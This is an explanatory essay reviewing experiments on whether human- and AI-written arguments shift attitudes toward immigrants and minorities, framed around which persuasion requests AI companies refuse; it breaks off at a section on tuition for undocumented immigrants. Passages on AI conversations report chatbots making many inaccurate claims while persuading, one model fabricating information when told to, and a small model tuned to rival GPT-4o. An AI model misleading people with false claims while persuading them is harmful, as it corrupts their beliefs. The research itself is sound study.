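# Do Persuasive Arguments for Exclusionary Views Change Attitudes? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Refusals

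## The question, the terms and the units of measurement

Psychologists and political scientists have long studied whether a persuasive message can change what people think of immigrants and minorities. Their results now matter to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI systems write persuasive text on request, because the companies must decide which requests the systems should refuse. Four requests mark out the ground:

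- A student wants a debate brief arguing that the country should admit fewer immigrants.
- A columnist wants an op-ed against admitting refugees.
- Someone wants a pamphlet that calls a religious minority inferior.
- A campaign group wants to set up a chatbot that will argue a case of this kind with strangers online.

The AI gives the student, the columnist and the pamphleteer a static message, meaning a finished text that people read without conversing with the AI. A person still has to publish it and find readers. The campaign group's chatbot persuades people directly, responding to each stranger's objections, and can hold thousands of conversations at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults either read a 200-word political message by the OpenAI model GPT-4o or talk with the same model. The conversation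 moved opinions 41% further than the message did.

The requests also differ in what they argue for. According to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, 29% of US adults wanted immigration decreased in June 2026, down from 55% in 2024. So the student's brief defends a common position, one that most Americans held two years earlier. The op-ed against refugees is also part of ordinary democratic argument. The pamphlet makes a claim about the worth of human beings, and dehumanising claims, such as that a group is vermin or subhuman, are only a little more extreme. People disagree in good faith about whether a shift of opinion toward lower immigration is a harm, but hardly anyone would defend a shift toward thinking a minority subhuman. Evidence about the brief also can't be applied to the pamphlet without a separate test, since readers may resist an insult to their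 neighbours more than they resist an argument about wages.

### What an argument might change

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, define exclusionary attitudes as "prejudice towards outgroups and opposition to policies that promote their well-being". An outgroup is a group of people whom someone sees as outside their own group, such as immigrants or a religious minority. The definition covers both a voter who despises immigrants and one who bears them no ill will but objects to subsidising their college tuition. Calling their attitudes exclusionary therefore does not determine whether either voter is wrong.

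Kalla and Broockman, who worked with door-to-door campaigns to reduce exclusionary attitudes, measure the two halves of the definition separately. Seven of their survey items concern feelings toward the group, such as whether the respondent would mind living in an area where undocumented immigrants live. Six concern policy, such as legal status for people whose families brought them to the country illegally as children.

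An argument might also change a factual belief (how many immigrants are there?), public expression (what will someone say when others can hear?) or behaviour (voting, giving money, refusing someone a job). Attitudes and these other outcomes change separately more often than one might expect. Americans tend to overestimate the number of immigrants. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019), giving respondents the true figure changed their beliefs about the number but hardly changed their attitudes toward immigration. Correcting some beliefs does seem to affect attitudes more than correcting others. Thorson and Abdelaaty found that correcting mistakes about how refugee admission works raised support for refugees substantially, whereas correcting mistakes about how many refugees there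 are, or how many receive welfare, did not.

Beliefs and political choices can even move in opposite directions. In *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues (2017) showed voters misleading statements on immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, during the 2017 French presidential campaign. Some of those voters then read the official figures, which improved their knowledge. The intention to vote for Le Pen rose by 5 percentage points with or without the correction.

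Public expression has to be measured separately from private opinion because people hide views they expect others to condemn. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017) made participants an offer tied to an anti-immigration organisation, and fewer accepted when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. That gap disappeared once participants came to think Donald Trump was more popular. An experiment that measured only private opinions would have missed the change.

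In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge almost 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations increased signing and shifted attitudes, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, though it rests on 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. None of the petitions was exclusionary (one asked the government to let asylum seekers work). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points somewhat the other way, because the AI beat human persuaders both at changing attitudes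 and at getting people to give real money to charity.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

People who read anti-immigration articles tend to oppose immigration already, so comparing them with non-readers reveals little about the articles' effect. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning at random what each person reads. The cheapest kind is the survey experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* defines as an experiment conducted within a survey. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, party, temperament and everything else, apart from chance differences, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from what they read.

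In a good design, the control group gets a placebo, something of the same general kind on an unrelated topic. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also knocked on the control group's doors and talked for about a minute about housing, gun violence or the news, so both groups consisted of people who open the door to a stranger. Guriev and colleagues gave their control group nothing to read, which leaves open how much of the 5-point rise came from Le Pen's arguments and how much from having to think about immigration at all. They added a group that read only the official figures, partly to separate the two, and concluded that drawing attention to immigration accounts for at least some of the effect.

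### Three units for one effect

The persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude between people randomly assigned to see an argument and people assigned to see something unrelated. Researchers report it in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

In an invented experiment with ten people in each group, participants rate the statement "The country should admit fewer immigrants" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A rating above 50 counts as agreement.

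| Group | Answers | Average | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80 | 50 | 4 of 10 |
| Argument A | 25, 35, 35, 45, 55, 55, 65, 75, 75, 85 | 55 | 6 of 10 |
| Argument B | 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 55 | 4 of 10 |

Both arguments raise the average from 50 to 55, an effect of 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale, so someone who saw only the average could not tell them apart. Argument A moves everyone up slightly, which takes two people who were just below the midpoint above it. Agreement therefore rises from 40% to 60%, an effect of 20 percentage points. Argument B only strengthens the agreement of people who already agreed, so its effect is 0 percentage points.

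The remaining unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the normal spread of answers. Answers in the placebo group lie 30, 20, 20, 10, 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 and 30 points from their average. The squares of those distances add up to 3,600. Dividing by nine, one fewer than the number of people, gives 400, and the square root of 400 is 20. The SD effect is then

(55 − 50) / 20 = 0.25

for both arguments. Had the survey offered a scale from 1 to 5 instead, the same shift would come out as 0.2 scale points against a spread of 0.8, which is again 0.25. That is the attraction of SD units: they let studies with different scales sit side by side. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 SD lifts the average reader of the argument above roughly 60% of the placebo group, where an argument with no effect would leave that reader above 50%. The price is that SD units feel remote from anything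 people do. It helps to know that an effect of 0.09 SD on Kalla and Broockman's policy items went with a rise from 29% to 33% in the average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported.

The abbreviation "pp" has two meanings in these studies. In the 2025 experiments on political conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a model told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 "pp", meaning points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, like the 5 points in the table. In the petition experiments, "pp" refers to a share of people, and the effect was 19.7 more signers in every hundred. The two figures therefore don't show that AI moves behaviour more than twice as far as opinion. The same team measured attitudes toward the petitions in SD units, dividing each person's change from before the conversation to after it by the spread of the earlier answers, and found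 an effect of 0.15.

With only ten people per group, luck alone could produce a gap of 5 points. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, estimate that researchers need about 3,200 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points, assuming the message reaches everyone it is meant to reach. If canvassers find only a fifth of their targets at home, a 5-point effect among the people they meet becomes a 1-point effect across the whole group, and the study needs about 80,000 people.

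### From a paid survey to the world

Most effects fade, and persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains when researchers ask the same people again weeks later. If argument A's effect falls from 5 points to 2 after a month, its persistence is 40%. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month.

How much of an effect seems to last also depends on the unit of measurement. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the cheaper college tuition that states offer their residents. Compared with a placebo video, the conversation raised support on a three-question index by 0.363 points on a 1 to 5 scale, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Five weeks later, 0.206 points remained,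 or 57% of the initial effect. On the tuition question alone, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still up by about 5 points at the follow-up, so only about 40% of the effect remained. The difference may come partly from the different questions and partly from counting supporters instead of averaging scores, since someone who moves from 45 to 55 out of 100 and slips back to 49 has kept some of the change but no longer counts as a supporter. The chatbot argued in favour of immigrants, and whether one arguing against them would be as persuasive is a separate question.

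All these participants were paid, and they gave the message more attention than most messages get. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants could not leave the page with the video or chatbot for the first 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues made some participants watch a campaign-style video and told them to watch carefully. They then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median guess was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. This range suggests that nobody has a good way to estimate real-world effects from survey effects.

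For an AI's answer to one of the four requests to do harm by persuasion, several things have to happen:

1. Somebody uses the text. Many a debate brief never leaves the student's laptop.
2. People see it. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation; of 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote the chatbot more than one message. Numbers like these vary enormously from one message to the next. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.
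3. Some of those people shift toward the exclusionary view.
4. The shift lasts until it can matter, for instance until an election or a decision about whom to hire.
5. It would not have happened anyway. If the columnist could have written an equally good op-ed alone, or copied one from a website, the AI's refusal would have spared refugees nothing. Counterfactual availability is the name for how easily the requester could have got an equally good argument elsewhere, and marginal harm is whatever harm remains after allowing for it.

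A break at any point stops this kind of harm, but not every kind. The pamphlet can frighten a member of the minority who finds it in the letterbox even if it changes no reader's opinion, and a neighbour who already agreed with it may now feel free to say so.

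## Survey experiments with exclusionary arguments written by people

Suppose a reader who wants to admit more refugees reads the columnist's op-ed against admitting them. There are three incompatible predictions about how the reader's opinion will respond. On the hardening view, the reader finds faults in the op-ed and ends up supporting refugees more strongly than before. A sceptic about persuasion expects no change, because one article rarely shifts a settled opinion. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) argues that almost everyone moves a little in the argument's direction, including people who began by disagreeing with it.

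What a refusal achieves depends on how readers respond to exclusionary arguments. If an argument hardens its opponents while encouraging its supporters, it partly defeats its own purpose. If it changes nobody's views, refusing to write the op-ed doesn't protect anyone's opinion of refugees, though the op-ed could still frighten or embolden people. The least comfortable possibility for an AI company is that supporters and opponents both move toward exclusion, because then every extra reader adds a small shift in that direction.

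### Why psychologists expected people to harden

The theory behind hardening is motivated reasoning. People want to reach the right answer, but they also want to keep the one they already have. When the second motive is stronger, they accept evidence for their own side with little scrutiny and look for flaws in everything else.

In a classic 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had students with views on capital punishment read about two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters crime and one undermining that conclusion. The students judged the study that supported their side better designed and reported that their convictions had grown stronger. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, recount later critics' objection that the students had only described how their opinions changed. When other researchers measured opinions directly, they did not find that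 they had hardened. Someone annoyed by opposing evidence may sincerely feel more convinced but give the same answer as before when asked for their opinion.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge replied in 2006 that those later researchers had used material too mild to provoke anyone. They showed students at Stony Brook University impassioned arguments from real interest groups about affirmative action and gun control, and many of the students held stronger attitudes afterward. Their paper brought motivated reasoning into the mainstream of political science.

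Hardening also matches everyday experience, which may be part of its appeal. In an early draft of the same book, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. The progressive's liking for the uncle drops from 90 out of 100 to 8. Support for the wall slips from 2 to 1, because the progressive now associates it even more with people like the uncle. Yet support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, since some of the uncle's points about security sank in. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an argument can infuriate a listener and still persuade them, even though anyone at the table would think the uncle had convinced nobody.

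### Tests of hardening

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Two used workers from the online labour market Mechanical Turk, and one used a nationally representative sample. The researchers found no hardening of views on any topic, although they had chosen conditions in which the theory predicts it.

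Coppock's leading example is a 1,000-word op-ed in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat tax. People who had read it and people who hadn't rated the idea on a scale from 1 to 7. On Mechanical Turk, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among people who work in or near policymaking in Washington, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

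"Parallel" overstates how similar these effects are. The Mechanical Turk Republicans moved twice as far as the Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 is more than twice its standard error (about 0.25), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect for Democratic policy professionals is small enough to be compatible with no movement at all. Coppock concedes that the claim of exactly equal effects is "trivially easy" to refute and defends a weaker one, that arguments don't move one group toward their position and another away from it. These data fit the weaker claim well, but that claim also allows for an argument to work best on people who already lean its way.

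Reading an op-ed or watching an advertisement typically has a small effect, around 5 percentage points or 0.1 SD in Coppock's summary. Some effects are larger. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five op-eds, including the flat-tax one, and found average shifts of about half a point on a 7-point scale, or roughly 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

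Coppock expects immigration to follow the same rule, with anti-immigration arguments lowering support for it among people on both sides. The book reanalyses and repeats an earlier experiment on how immigration is framed, but most of its other cases concern issues such as trade, surveillance, drone strikes and the minimum wage. So the evidence applies fairly directly to the student's brief and the columnist's op-ed, but we can only guess whether it applies to a pamphlet that calls a minority inferior.

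Perhaps few of these participants cared enough about flat taxes to harden their views when challenged. Velez and Liu addressed that objection by asking each participant to write down a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The OpenAI model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to each answer. These arguments were not written by people, but the experiments concern how people react to opposition, whoever writes it. Participants named 66 different issues. In the second of the five experiments, 76% said they had held their view for more than four years.

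In two experiments, participants read four one-sentence arguments that supported their position, opposed it, or were a mix of both. As motivated reasoning predicts, their comments were dismissive more often when an argument opposed their position (about 25%) than when it supported it (about 9%). Their attitudes still didn't harden, and where anything changed, participants became slightly less certain.

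Next, Velez and Liu recruited about 2,000 people and had the model write a passionate but civil paragraph against each person's view. Compared with reading something unrelated, reading the paragraph weakened people's agreement with their own position by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale, or 0.26 SD. Politically knowledgeable participants shifted the most, though in the theory they are the best equipped to resist. It seems that people can dismiss an argument and still be influenced by it.

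Participants' views did harden when Velez and Liu told the model to write vitriolic arguments. One participant who favoured free public universities read that "It is time to stop expecting handouts". Among 2,017 participants, paragraphs like this made people more willing to defend their position in public (by 0.19 scale points) and to make sacrifices for it (by 0.18). In a repeat with 1,922 people, vitriolic arguments again raised the willingness to make sacrifices, by 0.20, but did not change the willingness to defend the position in public. A civil version of the argument lowered the willingness to defend it publicly by 0.22.

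Velez and Liu changed the questions along with the tone, which complicates the comparison. So many people had chosen the top of the ordinary scales that any hardening of their views could not be recorded, so the last two experiments used new measures with more room at the top. Only the final experiment compares civil and vitriolic arguments on the same questions. In that experiment, the civil argument also slightly increased willingness to bear costs, by about half as much as the vitriolic one, but the increase was not reliable. Some hardening after abuse looks real to critics of the theory, but the effect is fragile.

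 Put more plainly, abuse sometimes hardens people, and the case for that rests mainly on one measure that moved in two experiments.

Velez and Liu's study is not good evidence that crude hatred repels readers, because the vitriol it tested was different. It attacked the participant's own opinion, and OpenAI's content filters kept out derogatory terms. The pamphlet attacks a third party, so a reader from the majority has not been insulted and may have no reason to get defensive.

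### Marine Le Pen's claims, with and without the facts

Coppock's thesis covers facts and arguments but not group cues (information about who supports a position), which can push rival camps in opposite directions. In real politics, exclusionary arguments are usually attributed to a politician. The French experiment by Guriev and colleagues tested arguments presented this way.

In March 2017 they surveyed 2,480 people of voting age in five regions where Le Pen's party was strong, and divided them at random into four equal groups. One group read three passages from Le Pen:

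- Pictures of arriving migrants showed 99% men, and men who leave their families behind are coming for money. (The UN refugee agency's figure for people crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 was 58% men.)
- Of the foreigners who settle in France, 95% don't work. (According to the national statistics institute, 44.9% of immigrants had jobs, against 51.1% of everyone else.)
- In the Second World War many French people had good reasons to flee, and yet they fought. (About 8 million civilians fled south in 1940.)

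Another group read the passages followed by the official figures, a third read only the figures, and the control group read nothing. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Outcome | Le Pen's claims | Claims plus official figures | Official figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to vote for Le Pen | +5 | +5 | +3, not significant |
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | +13 | +7 | no significant change |
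| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration policy | +5 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Knows the share of men among refugees | no significant change | +31 | +44 |

Correcting the facts greatly improved participants' knowledge of them and removed about half of the effect on beliefs about refugees' motives. Its effect on policy views is less clear. With the correction, agreement with Le Pen was no longer reliably higher than in the control group, but it wasn't reliably lower than in the uncorrected group either. The correction had no effect on voting.

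In the control group, 37% already intended to vote for Le Pen, so only the other 63% could be won over. The 5-point rise is about 8% of that 63%, a figure economists call the persuasion rate. Guriev and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen earlier estimates for voters, which range from 1% to 20% and average 10%.

The voting result is less secure than the results on knowledge because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for how people voted in 2012. The adjustment is reasonable. In the control group, 81% of Le Pen's 2012 voters planned to vote for her, compared with 24% of the rest, so accounting for past votes makes the estimate more precise. But participants reported their past vote after reading the texts, and it is fair to object to a result that depends on such an adjustment.

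To check the voting answers, Guriev and colleagues asked people only how many candidates on a list they supported, so that nobody had to admit to backing Le Pen. The groups ranked in the expected order, but the differences were too small to confirm with that sample. In another check, participants could share 10 euros with a randomly chosen participant and then with a Le Pen supporter. People who had read Le Pen's claims were less likely to give to the random participant but refuse the Le Pen supporter. This change in behaviour was small, but it involved real money and was in the same direction as the change in voting answers.

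The official figures contradicted Le Pen, but they didn't reduce support for her, even when people read only the figures. Among participants who initially overestimated unemployment among migrants, the figures raised her support by 5 points. That fits the idea that drawing attention to immigration is enough to help Le Pen. An accurate text can also help an exclusionary candidate, which complicates decisions about what an AI may write.

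### Advertisements about transgender people

Flores and colleagues (2021), in *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*, compared arguments for and against transgender people's rights. In June 2016 they surveyed 1,291 American adults. Some watched an advertisement from a 2015 referendum campaign in Houston, in which a hooded man follows a young girl into a public toilet. Its message was that a law protecting transgender people would let any man do this. Others watched an advertisement in which two people describe coming to accept a transgender colleague, and the rest saw no advertisement. They all then said whether transgender people should be able to use the toilets that match their gender identity, and answered twenty other questions about transgender people and their rights.

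The hostile advertisement had no significant effect on the toilet question or on the combined score for all the answers. The friendly one raised the combined score by 0.17 SD. It also raised support on the toilet question by 15 percentage points among straight white men and by 13 among everyone else.

The groups were too small to establish that the hostile advertisement changed nobody's attitudes, though the result suggests this if taken at face value. Only 210 people saw that advertisement on its own, and 239 were in the comparison group. A comparison this small would usually miss an effect of 0.1 SD, the size Coppock would predict. A 2017 experiment by Harrison and Michelson, discussed by Flores and colleagues, did find that safety warnings of this kind lowered support, in a sample of 443 Mechanical Turk workers.

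Flores and colleagues also asked half of their participants to first write about a time when they had suffered discrimination, hoping to make them more sympathetic, but the exercise made some less so. Straight white men who did the exercise and saw no advertisement scored 0.31 SD lower than those who did neither. Men in this group often recalled losing out because they were white or male, and many who wrote such accounts blamed affirmative action. Across the whole sample, people who did the exercise and then saw the hostile advertisement scored 0.25 SD below the control group. A feeling of grievance may therefore make people more receptive to an exclusionary message. However, the formal test of whether the exercise changed the advertisement's effect was not significant, so I would treat this as a hypothesis for further study.

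 It needs a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

Eight years later, Donald Trump's presidential campaign spent more than $20 million on television advertisements attacking transgender people. Ground Media (2024), a communications company, tested one of them on 19 October in a randomised trial of 1,981 adults, who saw either Trump's advertisement or an unrelated one. The company reported no significant shift in vote choice or likelihood of voting. However, support for policies that secure transgender people's access to healthcare dropped by 3.7 points, and comfort with having a transgender friend or relative dropped by 3.1. The drop was 3.5 points among people who said they already knew someone transgender.

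Ground Media had a stake in the result. It was running advertisements in support of transgender people with the advocacy organisation GLAAD, and a finding that attacks win no votes but do hurt people helps make the case for that work. Its announcement gives no group sizes and no margins of error for the individual results. If the company split the sample evenly and compared simple percentages, the margin of error on a share near 50% would be about 4 points either way, which is larger than any of the drops it reported. A finer scale or a statistical adjustment could have made the estimates more precise, but the announcement mentions neither.

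The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the advertisement failed politically. Among the 1,354 likely voters in the trial, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the trial could miss a shift of 1 or 2 points, which can decide a presidential election. Good Authority's *The GOP spent millions on anti-trans ads. Did it work?* (2024) lists the trial among studies suggesting that such advertisements don't change people's minds. That conflates attitudes with votes, because someone who becomes less willing to have a transgender friend has changed their mind, however they vote.

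### Is intolerance easier to teach than tolerance?

In *A Sober Second Thought*, a 1998 experiment, the political scientist James Gibson asked Russian survey respondents whether a group they disliked should have ordinary political rights, then presented arguments against their answers. Tolerant respondents were more easily persuaded than intolerant ones. If that holds generally, even a balanced supply of arguments would make a society less tolerant, and an AI that wrote equally well for both sides would not have a neutral effect.

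The asymmetry is hard to interpret because tolerant and intolerant people had to hear different arguments, and a warning about danger may simply be more persuasive than an appeal to equal rights. Gibson also studied people's willingness to grant rights to those they dislike, not the dislike itself.

The newer experiments offer little support for the asymmetry. Coppock's account implies that arguments for and against immigration should work about equally well, and in the experiment by Flores and colleagues the friendly advertisement outperformed the hostile one. But that experiment compared only one advertisement on each side, and the two came from different campaigns and told different stories. A proper test would use many matched pairs of arguments about the same group and assign them to participants at random.

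Hate speech may increase prejudice even without arguments. Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski (2018) combined two national surveys in Poland with an experiment, and concluded that exposure to hate speech makes people less sensitive to it and, through that, more prejudiced. The surveys can't establish which comes first, since prejudiced people probably spend more time where hate speech is common. Still, this study is closer to the pamphlet than the ones about flat taxes or refugee statistics. The mechanism it proposes depends on repetition, so an experiment in which people see one message and answer questions a minute later would largely miss it.

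### One exposure, measured at once

A single exposure to an exclusionary message within ordinary politics seems either to have no detectable effect on attitudes and voting intentions or to shift them by up to about 5 percentage points, usually in the message's direction. Beliefs about a specific claim can shift more, as they did on refugees' motives. Neither Guriev and colleagues nor Ground Media reported following up with their participants later, so how long these effects last is unknown.

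Other persuasion experiments give a rough guide to how much of an effect lasts. Coppock finds that a third to a half of the initial effect remains after ten days, which would reduce 5 points to about 2. The longer-term pattern is less clear. In the one study that lasted 30 days, the effects had faded somewhat by day ten and then held steady.

Survey experiments also include people who have already heard the message. By the time Ground Media ran its trial, the Trump campaign had aired its anti-transgender advertisements more than 55,000 times in battleground states, and many people in the control group had presumably seen one. Flores and colleagues, who showed the Houston advertisement to adults from across the United States, argue that safety warnings about toilets are so widespread that the advertisement may only have reinforced what viewers already had in mind. In both cases, the experiment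 measures the effect of one more viewing on people already familiar with the message. That is close to what an AI company needs to know about one more op-ed, but the added effect could be near zero even if the whole campaign had changed many minds.

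## Experiments in which AI argues policy questions, including immigration

An op-ed that an AI writes for the columnist is a static message, and researchers have tested AI-written static messages since 2022. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write messages of about 200 words in favour of various policies. In three experiments, 4,829 Americans rated a policy from 0 to 100, read either one of these messages or an unrelated text (such as one on the history of skiing), and then rated the policy again.

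The AI messages raised support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.6 points and for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8. On four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, the average rise was 3.2 points. Messages by ordinary people did about as well, raising support for the smoking ban by 3.4 points and for the assault weapons ban by 2.4. The people writing about the smoking ban were competing for a $100 prize. Of the people who read an AI message about assault weapons, 94% thought a human had written it.

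None of the six policies concerned immigrants or minorities. The models were also already old when the paper appeared. Bai and colleagues compared their GPT-3 messages with some by GPT-4, found the language similar and expected similar effects, but newer models may be more persuasive. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. These effects are roughly twice the American figure, though the countries and issues differ too much for a strict comparison.

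In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported a May 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 argued against each participant's position on immigration. People who wanted less immigration were given arguments for more, and vice versa. The researchers averaged answers to three questions, on border spending, the number of immigrants and business-sponsored visas. Across this experiment and a companion one on schools, the AI typically moved answers by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

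Most of the evidence in the immigration experiment comes from arguments in favour of immigrants, because more participants started out on the restrictive side and a programming error sent everyone with a neutral view a pro-immigration argument. Of the 1,270 people whom the AI tried to persuade, only 338 (27%) received an argument for restriction, and they were split across four versions of the treatment. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether AI can shift views on immigration, but a weak test of whether it can shift them toward exclusion.

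### What a conversation adds

The campaign group's chatbot would engage in overt persuasion, a conversation openly meant to change someone's view on a set topic. (In stealth persuasion, a chatbot inserts its arguments during ordinary use.) In the largest study of overt persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

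Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, a difference of 2.94 points (the paper's rounded figures put the advantage nearer 48%). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. The message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

Argyle and colleagues found that participants who had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 changed their views about as much as those who read a single generic message arguing the same case. A third group had a conversation modelled on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. This conversation had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

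Their experiment could have detected a 2-point difference, so its smaller size doesn't explain why it didn't find a 3-point one. The conversations differed, though. Those in the American experiment lasted a few minutes at most, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade one another. Short, folksy exchanges leave less room for facts, and facts may be the source of conversation's advantage. Nobody has tested that explanation on immigration.

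Tailoring messages and using larger models made the AI only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments, although public worry about AI persuasion has centred on both. Giving the AI information about a participant's views or background added 0.43 points on average. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different further training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points.

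Further training can also make a small model persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least a dozen drafts at each turn. This made a freely available model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign group that OpenAI turned away could in principle do the same, so a persuasive chatbot is easier to get elsewhere than a list of the leading products suggests. It would take work, though, because the researchers trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations with a known effect on opinion.

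*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that these effects keep fading after the first month. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had started at 7.3 points and was no longer detectable. An effect of about 2 points after that many months is small, but it's hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

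### Volume, speed and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight different sets of instructions. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the bare instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on non-judgmental listening and the exchange of personal stories. Across the eight sets, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

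The contest with human experts, which covered 18,978 conversations, tested this idea by slowing the AI down. The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and a say in which policies everyone would argue about. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI. Professional canvassers, who had typically held some 10,000 conversations before the contest, moved opinions 5.9 points less than the AI.

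A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't make the debaters reliably more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

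That restriction changed length, delay and content together, so it shows that the volume of claims matters but not why. Each claim might persuade people a little. More claims also make it more likely that one will suit the listener, and a long list can make a case look strong to someone who isn't weighing each item.

As chatbots make more claims, those claims become less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that worked would move the average participant by 15.9 points and those who initially disagreed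 by 26.1, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims quickly. But listeners are poor at detecting it. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

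An AI company might respond with a truth constraint, which lets the AI argue for a side but only with accurate claims. These findings suggest that such a rule would spare people some false beliefs but do little to stop them being persuaded, except where the AI ran out of accurate things to say. The student's brief for lower immigration could probably draw on plenty of accurate statistics.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots arguing for candidates also shifted voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

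### Tuition for undocumented immigrants, argued in both directions

The best direct evidence on AI persuasion on an exclusionary policy comes from Chen, Kalla and Le's two experiments with 19,145 Americans, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The experiments covered two issues, the minimum wage and whether undocumented immigrants should pay the reduced tuition that state colleges offer to residents. Opposing reduced tuition for undocumented immigrants is a common and lawful position, much closer to the student's brief than to the pamphlet.

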